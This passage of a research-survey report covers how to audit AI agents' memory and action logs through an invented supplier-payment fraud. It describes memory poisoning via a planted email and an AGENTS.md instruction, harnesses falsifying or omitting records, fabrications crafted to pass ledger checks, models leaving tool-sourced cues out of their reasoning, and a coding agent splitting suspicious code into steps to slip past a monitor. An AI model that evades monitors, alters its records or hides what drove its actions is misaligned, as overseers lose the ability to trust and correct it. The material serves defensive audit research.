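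An operator could get more precise lineage by consolidating entries in smaller groups. If one model call merged only the two Alder entries, the merged entry would have exactly two parents, and nobody would need to estimate which entries it came from. This would take more model calls, and the software would first have to decide which entries belonged together.

Common tests of memory may not reveal that anything is missing. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still score well on general recall. The agent could answer "Who supplies our timber?" correctly after the email's date and sender had disappeared. They want every operation on an agent's memory to preserve provenance, and they suggest six things to ask about anything an agent saves:

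- **Authority:** what allows it to influence an action?
- **Scope:** which users, tasks and tools may use it, and for how long?
- **Mutability:** can someone revise, replace or lock it?
- **Provenance:** which source, time and transformation produced it?
- **Recoverability:** can someone undo what followed from it?
- **Actionability:** is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act?

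The merged Alder entry does badly on several of these. The June email was at most evidence that Alder might have changed its account, but the merged entry reads like a standing instruction to pay. It also has no links to the earlier entries, so the owner can't tell which payments to review. Ding and colleagues have drafted a test, AOEP-v0, that scores how well a system handles changes to its memory and recovers from mistakes, rather than scoring only its answers. Their pilot illustrates which necessary fields current memory software doesn't expose.

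An operator that has to shorten the history can at least keep the warning. C2PA lets software prune or summarise part of a file's history while keeping a label for what that part contained. A merged memory entry could similarly carry the label "includes details from an unverified email". That would be enough to stop the July payment, though an investigator would need the full history to find the email.

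### A watermark in place of provenance fields

Another weakness of storing provenance in labelled fields beside the text is that whoever rewrites an entry could also rewrite the fields that describe its origin. *MemMark* considers an investigator who has only a final copy of the memory store, because the logs are missing or the suspect controlled them. For that investigator, relying on the fields would be circular. As a fallback for such cases, *MemMark* proposes hiding a watermark in the choices that the software makes when it saves entries.

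When an agent saves a fact, several versions are often equally good. The software might choose between two wordings, update one existing entry or another, or link the new fact to either of two related ones. *MemMark* asks the model for four possible answers and how strongly it prefers each, then uses a secret key to choose among them. A simplified example with two wordings shows the idea:

1. The model offers "Alder: pay to account ending 4471" with a preference of 60% and "Pay Alder at account ending 4471" with 40%.
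2. The software combines the secret key with the context to calculate a number between 0 and 1 that looks random.
3. If the number is below 0.6, the software saves the version with the 60% preference. Otherwise it saves the other.
4. Later, someone with the key repeats the calculation and checks whether the saved version matches.

Across many entries, the choices still follow the model's preferences, so they look like ordinary variation to anyone without the key. A single match could easily happen by chance, but a long series of matches is strong evidence that a system with the key wrote the store. The choices can also encode an identifier, which was 40 bits long in the tests.

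The researchers tested the watermark with two memory systems and three models on ten long conversations. They recovered all 40 bits from the final store with the correct key, compared with 15% with the wrong key. They could not recover an identifier from signed provenance fields without a watermark. The average score for answering questions from memory fell from 0.2816 to 0.2804, a drop of 0.4%, but the score rose by about 4% on A-MEM and fell by about 5.5% on Graphiti.

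Tampering weakened the watermark but usually left traces. On A-MEM, average recovery fell from about 90% under the weakest attacks that edited saved text to 47% under the strongest. Deleting entries left the identifier fully recoverable from the rest, and the verifier detected that some records were missing.

The method still relies on each memory entry carrying the data needed to repeat the choice and a signed summary of the session. An attacker without the keys can't forge this evidence but could delete it. The researchers leave attackers who adapt to the watermark for future work. They also leave periodic summarising, so nobody yet knows whether the watermark would survive the kind of consolidation that merged the Alder entries.

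Even an intact watermark can show only that the furniture maker's system wrote an entry. Unlike a lineage record, it can't show that the account number came from the email of 12 June. It could help the furniture maker prove that a stolen or transferred memory store was its own. It would be much less useful to a bank that distrusted the furniture maker, because the furniture maker would hold the key and could watermark a false entry.

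## Whether the record is complete, and who should write it

Suppose the furniture maker's harness displayed the warning about Alder's new bank details on 12 June but never logged it. The log would still pass every check described so far, because those checks cover only what the harness wrote down.

Financial auditors ask separately whether a record is true and whether it is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows two terms for this from the auditing standard ISA 315. "Occurrence" means that the recorded events happened, and "completeness" means that the record includes every event. A hash chain passes verification even if a log line was invented, which violates occurrence, or skipped, which violates completeness.

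### How today's harnesses keep records

*Hearsay*, which Dai and colleagues published in September 2026 and extended that November, begins with an audit of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. A model read each framework's source code and had to cite a file and line number for every verdict. A model from another vendor then repeated the audit. None of the sixteen frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check independently. Three kept a log that preserves old entries, but each framework wrote that log itself. The other thirteen kept no such log. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

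The researchers then ran five of the frameworks (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software bugs. Each framework attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes. There were three sets of runs.

| Model driving the harness | Harnesses | Runs | Main purpose |
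|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 140 | Test how well readers understand the records |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 140 | Test automatic checks on unfamiliar records |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 84 | Test automatic checks with every rule fixed beforehand |

In 28 further runs, they made aider falsify its record. These are the runs mentioned earlier, in which the hash chain verified every time. In half of them, aider left out the model's first reply. In the other half, it added a paragraph that the model had never produced, reporting that all the tests had passed.

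Unmodified software also left tool calls out of its records. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once, or included an argument that SWE-agent didn't accept, SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested another. It notified the model of the rejection but didn't save the rejected reply or the notice. As a result, 19 of its 28 records with GPT-5.5 were missing tool calls that the model had made, 37 out of 412 in total.

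A gap like this could change the outcome of the Alder dispute. If the model had replied on 3 July with two tool calls, one to check Alder's details and one to pay, a harness like SWE-agent would have rejected both and asked for a single call. The model might then have sent only the payment call, and the log would show no attempt to check the details.

Most records had no such gap. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account of the same runs and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. But a reader could not tell from a record alone whether it was one of the 33.

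### Whether a careful reader would notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an investigator could spot a false record by reading it closely. They altered each of 115 records by removing one item, rewriting one or adding something that never happened. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably tell which one was altered. Three models and twenty people then judged the records one at a time.

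| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Clean records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three per record) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it raised false alarms on two in five clean records. Larger alterations were no easier to detect than smaller ones.

Even asking directly did not help the models recognise a missing reply. The researchers asked two of them whether the falsified aider records were faithful accounts. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted more of the honest records (11 of 14) than the incomplete ones (8 of 14). The invented paragraph was easier to catch, because it described a test run for which the record held no output. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged it all 14 times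 when asked whether the record was faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it repeated the paragraph every time as the agent's own report.

The records were still useful for diagnosis. With a record, the three models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. The models were much worse at judging their evidence. Each had to quote the passages it relied on and label those that rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude Sonnet 5 put that label on 87% of its quotations, while a mechanical check supported the label for 69%. Gemini's figures were 96% and 41%, and DeepSeek's were 94% and 48%. If a bank asked a model to read the furniture maker's log, the model might therefore explain the fraud correctly but be too confident that the log proved it.

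Stronger models released since then may be better at noticing contradictions within a record. However, an omission may not create a contradiction, and in that case no reader could find it.

### When two histories leave the same records

Zhao gives a short proof of this point. An auditor tests a claim, such as "nobody dismissed a warning about Alder", using a fixed rule that returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

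Suppose the harness never displayed a warning on 12 June. The log would be identical if the harness had displayed one, an employee had dismissed it, and the harness had logged neither event. The rule must therefore return the same result in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a warning, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

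No computation on the log can distinguish the two histories. The log has the same entries in both, so its signatures and hashes are the same, as are any checkpoints held by an outside witness. Only a record that differs between the histories can distinguish them, and someone other than the harness has to write it.

Zhao illustrates the argument with an invented case, modelled on a law firm, in which an agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before it goes out, and the approval must name the recipient and identify the file. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server stores the approvals, and a mail gateway logs every message that leaves the firm.

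The agent's log for March is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies. It lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway's log lists four from the same account. The extra email has three possible explanations:

- The agent sent it by a route that its log doesn't cover.
- The agent's log dropped the entry.
- A person sent it from the agent's account.

The authorisation server has no approval for this email, but that doesn't yet prove a violation, because the policy claim covers only emails the agent sent. The result is "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, identifies the sender. If the agent sent it and the approval log is complete, the email disproves the firm's claim. Without the gateway, the auditor would have had three properly signed entries and no reason to look for a fourth entry.

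It is much easier to show that a firm broke its email-approval policy than to show that it complied. One unapproved email sent in March proves a violation that month, even if half the other records have disappeared. To show that the firm complied, an auditor needs an independent record that would have revealed any violation, and must match every email in it to an approval. For the same reason, a company can't support the statement that its agent "logs every action" with the agent's log alone.

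In the furniture maker's case, the bank has a role like the mail gateway's. Its statement lists every payment from the account, including any missing from the agent's log. An auditor would compare the two, since a payment that appears only on the statement points to an omission from the log, and one that appears only in the log points to a false entry. But the bank has no record of the June warning or the memory entry. Zhao therefore suggests that guidance ask each operator to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely.

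The proof assumes that the independent writer is accurate and that the audited party can't alter the writer's records. A gateway that the furniture maker runs itself may not meet those conditions. The email case is a teaching example and includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how well comparing two records works in practice.

### Testing a second writer

Dai and colleagues built and evaluated a second writer for the record. They placed recorders at two points that a harness can't avoid. One is a proxy between the harness and the model that logs each request and reply. The other runs on the computer and logs every program that starts, every file that changes and every exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes to show whether it succeeded. Both recorders write to a ledger outside the harness. A hash chain links the ledger's rows, and a public service timestamps the latest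 row.

Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. It reports anything found only in the ledger as an omission, and anything found only in the record as an invention or a rewrite. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines to split the file into comparable pieces. Some formats also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds, such as an error message.

| Test | False or altered records reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
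|---|---|---|
| Aider falsifying its record as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, on unfamiliar records | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 after wider exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Cline and opencode with GPT-5.5, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

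The DeepSeek runs best show what an operator would see when first connecting an unfamiliar harness. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the checks flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness had saved the last tool output of a run but had no reason to send it to the model, so the proxy never recorded it. Extending the exemptions cut the false alarms to one, but the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading these records, so that figure is too optimistic.

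The researchers therefore settled all the rules and exemptions before producing the GPT-5.5 records. The check for inventions and rewrites then flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions correctly reported 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. When the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger from a different task, the software flagged every one, so the rules were not simply too lenient to raise an alarm.

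They also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add an undetectable fabrication to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new wording failed. The other 35 repeated a sentence the model had written elsewhere in the run, and all of them passed because the software checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. In the furniture maker's log, a harness could pass the same check by copying a genuine "bank details confirmed" from one supplier's invoice to another's. A one-line change, which in most cases lets each ledger row support only one sentence, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline.

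A harness can defeat the proxy by giving the model the same false information that it saves. To test this, the researchers changed failing test results into passing ones before the model received them. The proxy logged the false results, so the ledger and the record agreed. The exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to falsify, and the check raised no alarm in 14 normal runs. Exit codes would help less with invoices, because a program that looks up Alder's bank details and finds a mismatch may still finish normally and report success.

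The storage burden is modest, since the ledger has to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the recorder kept each rewrite. The proxy typically took about a millisecond per call.

The gain came from the automatic comparison. When Dai and colleagues simply gave the model readers the ledger along with the record, the readers were no better at naming the fault. A rule that required operators to keep a second record but didn't require anyone to compare it with the first might achieve very little.

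### What the second writer can't settle

The tests assumed an honest operator. A dishonest operator that runs both recorders can rewrite the ledger and the harness's record to match each other. The model provider's copy of each call guards against this because the operator can't change it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the checks gave the same results when run on the provider's copies.

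This defence is not always available. Cline and opencode stream their requests, and the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for Cline and 234 of 316 for opencode. The researchers also collected the GPT-5.5 copies within 24 hours, so the test does not show whether an investigator could still obtain them three months later. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no outside provider to ask for copies.

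Some material falls outside both recorders. The checks don't cover the prompts that a harness writes. If a harness alters the final tool output of a run, the ledger contains only an exit code to compare with it. The experiments covered short programming tasks under a single operator, so the detection rates may not carry over to an agent that handles email and payments for months.

### Where a recorder can sit

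Dai and colleagues combined two positions, and a rule could call for others. Each position captures different events and requires the auditor to trust different people.

**The harness** usually writes the record, and this arrangement is the easiest to falsify. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) contrasts agents with operating systems, in which the kernel, the system's privileged core, writes the audit trail. An agent's transcript comes from the process under audit and sits in files that the agent's own tools can modify. In the paper's tests of three command-line agents, two rewrote their transcripts in "bypass mode". All three loaded a forged entry as a user message when they resumed a session, so a false record can mislead the agent as well as the auditor.

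Moving the log into a separate program doesn't help if that program depends on the agent's reports. In Zhang's system for personal computers, the agent runs a command itself and then submits hashes of the input and output. The recorder checks the submission's format but not whether the hashes correspond to anything real. It also logs only actions that pass a permission check and fit within the agent's resource budget. In one test of 20 actions, it recorded the 15 permitted ones but not the five it refused. Zhang regards this as a reasonable trade-off because the budget limits repeated attempts, and notes that an operator could log refusals. For the Alder investigation, a record of an agent's refused attempt to pay an unknown account might be the most useful entry in the log.

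A **tool gateway** sits between the agent and its tools and decides whether each call may go ahead. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes one that runs on a separate machine the agent can't access and adds every decision to a hash-chained log. In tests with two agent products, however, the model carried out the sensitive action with the product's built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. The operator therefore has to disable those tools, and the auditor has to confirm that they are disabled. By default, the gateway only gives permission, so its log records that it allowed a payment but not whether the payment went through.

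Kodathala's gateway can close some of these side routes by holding the passwords and access keys and releasing them only for approved calls. If the furniture maker's agent can't log in to the bank any other way, every payment has to pass through the gateway. The auditor must still trust whoever runs the gateway, and someone outside must hold a checkpoint of its log.

A recorder in the operating system captures what programs do, whether or not the harness reports it. Several recent designs use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. *AgentSight* (2025) uses it to observe what the agent exchanges with the model and what it does on the computer. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks which programs wrote and read each file. In a controlled test, it reconstructed a chain of events between programs that was missing from the agent software's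 own trace. Its recorder slowed the test tasks by 0.2% to 3.5%.

Such recorders log what a program does, but not necessarily what it means. An entry may show that a program wrote 80 bytes to a file without showing that the agent had saved a supplier's bank account details. *Agent-Warden* does not try to recover the model's purpose. It also assumes that the kernel is sound and that nobody has misused the privileged program that loads the recorder. Those assumptions are fair for an ordinary agent, but the owner of the furniture business probably has administrator rights over its computers and could switch the recorder off.

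The model provider's copy is outside the operator's control and includes the exact text that reached the model, but it doesn't cover what the harness did with the model's reply. A provider that also supplies the harness, or that a customer blames for a loss, may have its own interest in the outcome.

**Secure hardware.** A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's operating system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use these environments for biometric checks and cloud companies offer them as "confidential computing". The environments allow remote attestation, in which the processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A bank could compare that measurement with the one expected for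 a recorder's published version to confirm that the furniture maker was running that version.

*Agent Flight Recorder* proposes this for its gateway as future work. The bank could then check which program was running instead of trusting the operator to leave the recorder on. An attacker could still compromise the attestation key or use a side channel (an indirect route) outside the part of the system that the attestation covers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the reliability of the evidence depends on the hardware design, the manufacturer's signing system and an up-to-date list of approved software.

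*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a verifier who doesn't know what the attested code does learns only that some particular code ran. If the recorder is a trade secret, an independent reviewer can inspect it and publish its hash with the findings. Attestation also doesn't make the record complete, because the attested recorder may skip refused actions and some payments may never reach it.

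| Position | What it can capture | What it can miss | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Everything the harness handles | Anything the harness skips or falsifies | The harness's developer and the operator |
| Tool gateway | Tool calls that pass through it | Built-in tools and the harness's internal steps | Whoever runs the gateway and closes the other routes |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections | The meaning of the activity, and events on other machines | The computer's administrator |
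| Model provider | Requests to the model and its replies | Actions taken afterwards, and calls no longer stored | The provider |
| Secure hardware | Whatever the protected recorder captures | Whatever that recorder misses | The chip manufacturer and whoever reviewed the code |

No recording position covers everything, so the choice depends on whom the auditor distrusts. An operating-system recorder is a good check on a faulty harness but a poor one on a dishonest owner. To check the owner, the furniture maker's bank would do better to use its own payment records and the model provider's copies.

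### Memory writes and reads

An outside party usually has a record of a payment because payments leave the business, but memory operations may never leave the harness. When the agent paid Alder's invoice on 3 July, the harness searched a store that could have been a file on the same computer, and copied the result into the prompt. That search involved no tool call for a gateway to log. The table covers the main memory operations in the Alder case, assuming the store is on the furniture maker's computer.

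| Operation | Tool gateway | Recorder of model traffic | Operating-system recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June: the model calls a tool to save account 9052 | Only if the memory tool goes through the gateway | The full text, in the model's reply | A change to a file |
| 30 June: a background process merges the Alder entries | Probably nothing | The text, but only if that process's model calls pass through the recorder | A change to a file |
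| 3 July: the harness retrieves the merged entry | Probably nothing | The text, in the request to the model | A read of a file |
| August: the owner deletes the entry directly from the store | Nothing | Nothing | A change to a file |

A recorder of model traffic is especially useful for checking retrieval logs, because a memory entry can affect the model only if its text appears in a request. If the harness logged no retrieval on 3 July but the request contained "Alder: monthly supplier, pay to account ending 9052", the log is incomplete. An automatic check could look for text in each request that didn't come from the user, a tool or a logged retrieval. Someone would have to build this check, because Dai and colleagues' checks leave out the prompts that a harness writes, and their short runs didn't test memory carried between sessions.

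The same recorder can't detect a change made directly to the store. To detect one, the auditor needs either the operating system's record or a comparison between the store and the log. An operating-system recorder may also be able to connect a write in one session with a read in another. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents load when a session begins. In one session, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into the file. In a later session, another agent read the file and ran the command when given an ordinary request.

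*AgentLoupe* reads the agent's traffic with the model just before encryption and gives each new prompt an identifier. When the agent writes a file, *AgentLoupe* attaches the identifier to that file inside the kernel. This made it possible to trace the later session's read back to the model call that had produced the instruction. Bao and colleagues argue that *AgentSight* would miss the connection, because it relies on events being close in time and on which programs started which. The added tracking slowed three test tasks by 4.5% to 8%.

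This is close to what an investigator would want for the 12 June entry, but the evidence is two case studies, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the recorder misses a link or adds a false one. The identifier also applies to a whole file, so if the furniture maker's agent keeps all its suppliers in one file, the record would link the July session to that file but not to the Alder entry itself.

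Hosted memory changes who can act as the second writer. If the store is on a vendor's servers, a recorder on the furniture maker's computer captures at most the traffic to and from those servers, and misses any merging the vendor does overnight. The vendor can log every read and write, and Anthropic's version history already logs writes. Such a history is independent of the furniture maker, so the bank could use it to check the owner's account. It is less independent if the same vendor also supplies the harness and the dispute is about whether the harness worked properly.

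*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes that the harness write a hash-chained record whenever information moves from one part of the system to another, including into memory and back into a prompt. In one of its examples, which resembles the Alder fraud, an agent reads a malicious web page, saves some of the content to memory, and in a later session retrieves it and takes a prohibited action. Records at each step would make that sequence much easier to follow. But the harness would write them all, so an auditor would still need something to compare them with.

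An operator could provide it by putting the memory store behind a separate service, much as *aiAuthZ* puts tools behind a gateway. The service would hold the only key to the store and log every read and write before carrying it out. A harness then couldn't save or retrieve an entry without the service recording it, although the agent could still keep notes elsewhere. If the furniture maker ran the service, it could alter that record too, so the bank would want an outside company to run the service or at least hold its checkpoints.

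## What a complete record still does not show

Suppose an outside company runs the memory service and logs every read and write, the agent's list of payments matches the bank's statement, and nothing in the records is missing, invented or altered. The bank's investigator can establish that the merged Alder entry was in the prompt on 3 July and that the agent then paid account 9052. This doesn't prove that the entry caused the payment, or that the agent could only have got the account number from its memory store.

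### Memory outside the store

On 12 June the agent might also have typed 9052 into the furniture maker's supplier spreadsheet. If the owner later deleted the memory entry but not the spreadsheet row, the agent could find the number again when the next Alder invoice arrived, so the spreadsheet would work as memory. Ding and colleagues count many things besides the memory store as lasting state, including task lists, login credentials, workspaces shared by several agents, and the model's parameters.

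Ordinary files can have a large effect on whether an agent's later work succeeds. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a benchmark called ChainSWE, in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each task began with a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier work. In the benchmark, 48% of the later failures were attributed to the inherited code. An investigator who looked only at the agents' memory entries would miss that cause.

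A rule could cover some of these routes more easily than others.

| Where the information is | How it reaches a later session | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Files, code comments and spreadsheets | The agent opens the file again | Log a hash of each file the agent reads, and treat any file an agent wrote as memory |
| Messages on outside websites | The agent, or another one, reads the post | Log the text when it comes in |
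| Another agent's memory | The agents exchange messages or share a store | Send the entry's identifier with the message, so that an investigator can join the two logs |
| Model weights | Someone trains the model on past sessions | Log the model version, and keep a list of the sessions used in training |

Everything in the first three rows has to enter the prompt before it can affect the agent, so a rule that covers the full prompt would catch the spreadsheet row and the kind of notes that agents left on GitHub during AISI's exercise. But if the furniture maker's agent had told the accountant's agent about Alder's "new" account, the rule would not reach the accountant's agent, and the accountant would need to keep a record too.

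Information stored in a model's weights is the hardest to trace. A model trained on the furniture maker's old sessions might produce 9052 even when its prompt contains nothing about Alder. A list of training sessions would show that the model could have learned the number from them, but not that it did. A small business that rents its model from a provider may never see such a list.

### Presence and influence

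Wang and colleagues distinguish using a log entry from depending on it, which a reader of the log can easily confuse. An agent "uses" an entry when the harness puts it in the prompt, which software can record directly. An action "depends on" an entry if the agent would have acted differently without it. Someone has to infer dependence, because the log of a single run doesn't show what the agent would have done without the entry.

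Most of what an agent retrieves may have no visible effect. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) recorded 8,000 attempts at programming tasks by an agent running GPT-6 Luna with one of three memory systems. Another model read the recordings and judged what the agent did with each memory entry it received. On average, 71.5% to 98.6% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant to the task, depending on the memory system. The agent left 51% to 80% of the relevant entries unused.

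The agent acted on 714 entries. For 213 of them, the judge couldn't determine whether the entry had helped, harmed or made no difference, even with the whole recording and the correct solution. For 51.8% of the 714, the first action that the judge credited to the entry came after the step in which the entry arrived, so an auditor who checked only the next action would have missed the entry's influence.

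An agent that looks up one supplier's bank details would probably use more of what it retrieves. These figures also depend on a model's interpretation of the recordings, and Xu and colleagues don't present them as proof of causation.

### Rerunning the session without the entry

An investigator could directly test whether the entry influenced the July payment by running the session again without it.

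1. Restore the prompt, files and tools as they were just before the agent chose an account.
2. Replace the bank's payment system with a stand-in, so that the reruns don't send money.
3. Run the agent many times with the Alder entry in the prompt, and count the payments to 9052.
4. Do the same without the entry, and compare the counts.

One rerun of each kind isn't enough, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. The causes include rounding and how providers batch requests. Shah's software therefore reports how often each outcome occurs, with a confidence interval. The table shows the same kind of interval for Alder, using invented results.

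| Reruns of each kind | Payments to 9052 with the entry | Payments to 9052 without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (95% interval: 44% to 100%) | 0 (0% to 56%) |
| 20 | 19 (76% to 99%) | 2 (3% to 30%) |

With three reruns, the intervals overlap. With 20, the investigator could conclude that the entry made the payment much more likely, but not that the real payment would certainly have gone elsewhere without it. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting when memory misleads an agent, uses three pairs of reruns for each suspect memory and takes a majority vote. Both runs in a pair start from the same saved state and random seed, which removes some of the variation. That may be enough to flag an entry for inspection, but a bank disputing a loss would want stronger evidence.

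The investigator also has to decide what to replace the entry with. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents behave differently when their saved experience is removed or corrupted. Damaging detailed records of past tasks usually hurt performance, while damaging condensed summaries often made little difference. In one system that stored only summaries, removing them lowered success on web tasks, but replacing their text with meaningless characters had almost no effect. Some of the benefit apparently came from the presence of text, regardless of its content.

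Zhao and colleagues partly blame vague summaries, so an exact account number may have more influence. The investigator could test this by changing 9052 in the memory entry to a third account number. If the agent then paid that account, the number in memory would have determined where the money went.

**Imperfect restoration.** A saved state can match its hash and still not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the model with a fixed script to rule it out as a cause of differences, then restored 24 saved states and compared each with the original run. With a 5% tool failure rate, 9 of the 24 diverged from the original, and with a 20% rate, 20 did.

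Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem. The saved state omitted the current position in the random number sequence that decided which tools failed. Once the researchers restored that too, every run matched. The tasks' final results were the same throughout, and the test doesn't show how much such differences would affect a real model. Even so, an investigator should first rerun the session unchanged and check that the rerun matches the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier replay method for which this kind of match had been measured and reported.

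**More than one cause.** Suppose the July invoice also had 9052 printed on it. If the investigator removed only the memory entry, the agent could still copy the number from the invoice, and if the investigator changed only the invoice, the agent could still use its memory. Either test alone would suggest that the source it targeted didn't matter. The investigator needs four sets of reruns: with both sources, with each one alone, and with neither.

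Shah describes the opposite problem, in which a failure requires two mistakes and each then looks fully responsible. The software divides responsibility by averaging each step's effect over different combinations of suspect steps. In an artificial test with a known answer, it gave the two steps jointly to blame scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step a score near zero. The number of combinations doubles with each additional suspect step, reaching 1,024 for ten, so the software tests only a sample of them.

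**Effects that had already spread.** If the agent had copied 9052 into the spreadsheet in June, a rerun from July without the memory entry would leave the spreadsheet row in place, so it would measure only what the entry added on the day of the payment. To measure the full effect of the fraudster's email, the investigator would have to restart from before 12 June and replay three weeks of work.

### Reasons the agent gives

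Reading the agent's reasoning would take much less work than rerunning the session. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. But a model can rely on a source without mentioning it there, and this seems to be more common when the information comes from a tool. Even if the July chain of thought reads "memory gives 9052, so I will pay that account", an auditor can't rule out that the agent also relied on a source it didn't mention.

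In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with public weights on questions such as how a county should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Most prompts included a cue to the user's leanings, worded the same way whether it appeared in the user's message or in a tool's result. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. When an answer followed the user's preference, they checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

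All 15 models stated that decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models were also less open when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. Agents often receive memory entries as tool results, so an auditor should expect the stated reasoning to omit some of those entries.

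Asking models for sources didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told them to give the source of each relevant piece of information, the gap in unstated tailoring narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message.

The study used opinion questions, and other evidence supports giving stated reasoning more credit. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) swapped the written reasoning between paired prompts that differed in whether a file was locked. Two small models tended to act on the reasoning they were given, even when it conflicted with the prompt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and notes that a model may mention one only in a final check, after reaching its answer another way. Stated reasoning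 can therefore be good evidence of what an agent planned to do, but a poor account of what influenced the plan.

An agent's final reply may reveal even less than its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, by keyword analysis, models acknowledged a hint in 87.5% of reasoning passages but only 28.6% of answers. A log that keeps only the agent's replies would lose much of that evidence.

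### Who reads the record

Someone also has to look at the record and recognise a bad decision. If the furniture maker's agent produces 2,000 log entries a week, spending one minute on each would take more than 33 hours.

People who use agents tend to check fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many of them were still watching. Across Anthropic's wider business, 73% of agents' tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot. These involvement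 figures are a model's estimates from single tool calls, and they don't measure how carefully anyone looked.

Software development has better records, because developers submit code changes as pull requests that others can review before accepting them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that people had not reviewed over half of the agent-written changes accepted in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. However, in 40.1% of cases the only person to examine an agent's change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The paper also cites a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

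Much of the reviewing is automated. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 57.63% of the reviewed agent-written changes had reviews only from other agents, and 8.08% only from people. The rest had both. Some developers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

Automated monitors can review far more activity than people can. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitors 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, and that people see only the interactions that look problematic. In one case an agent split a suspicious piece of code into small steps so that no single step looked wrong. A person who sampled individual log entries could easily have missed it. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour. Rewriting them made such incidents less frequent but didn't end them. Monitors also have limits, including the overconfidence that Dai and colleagues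 found in models that read agents' records.

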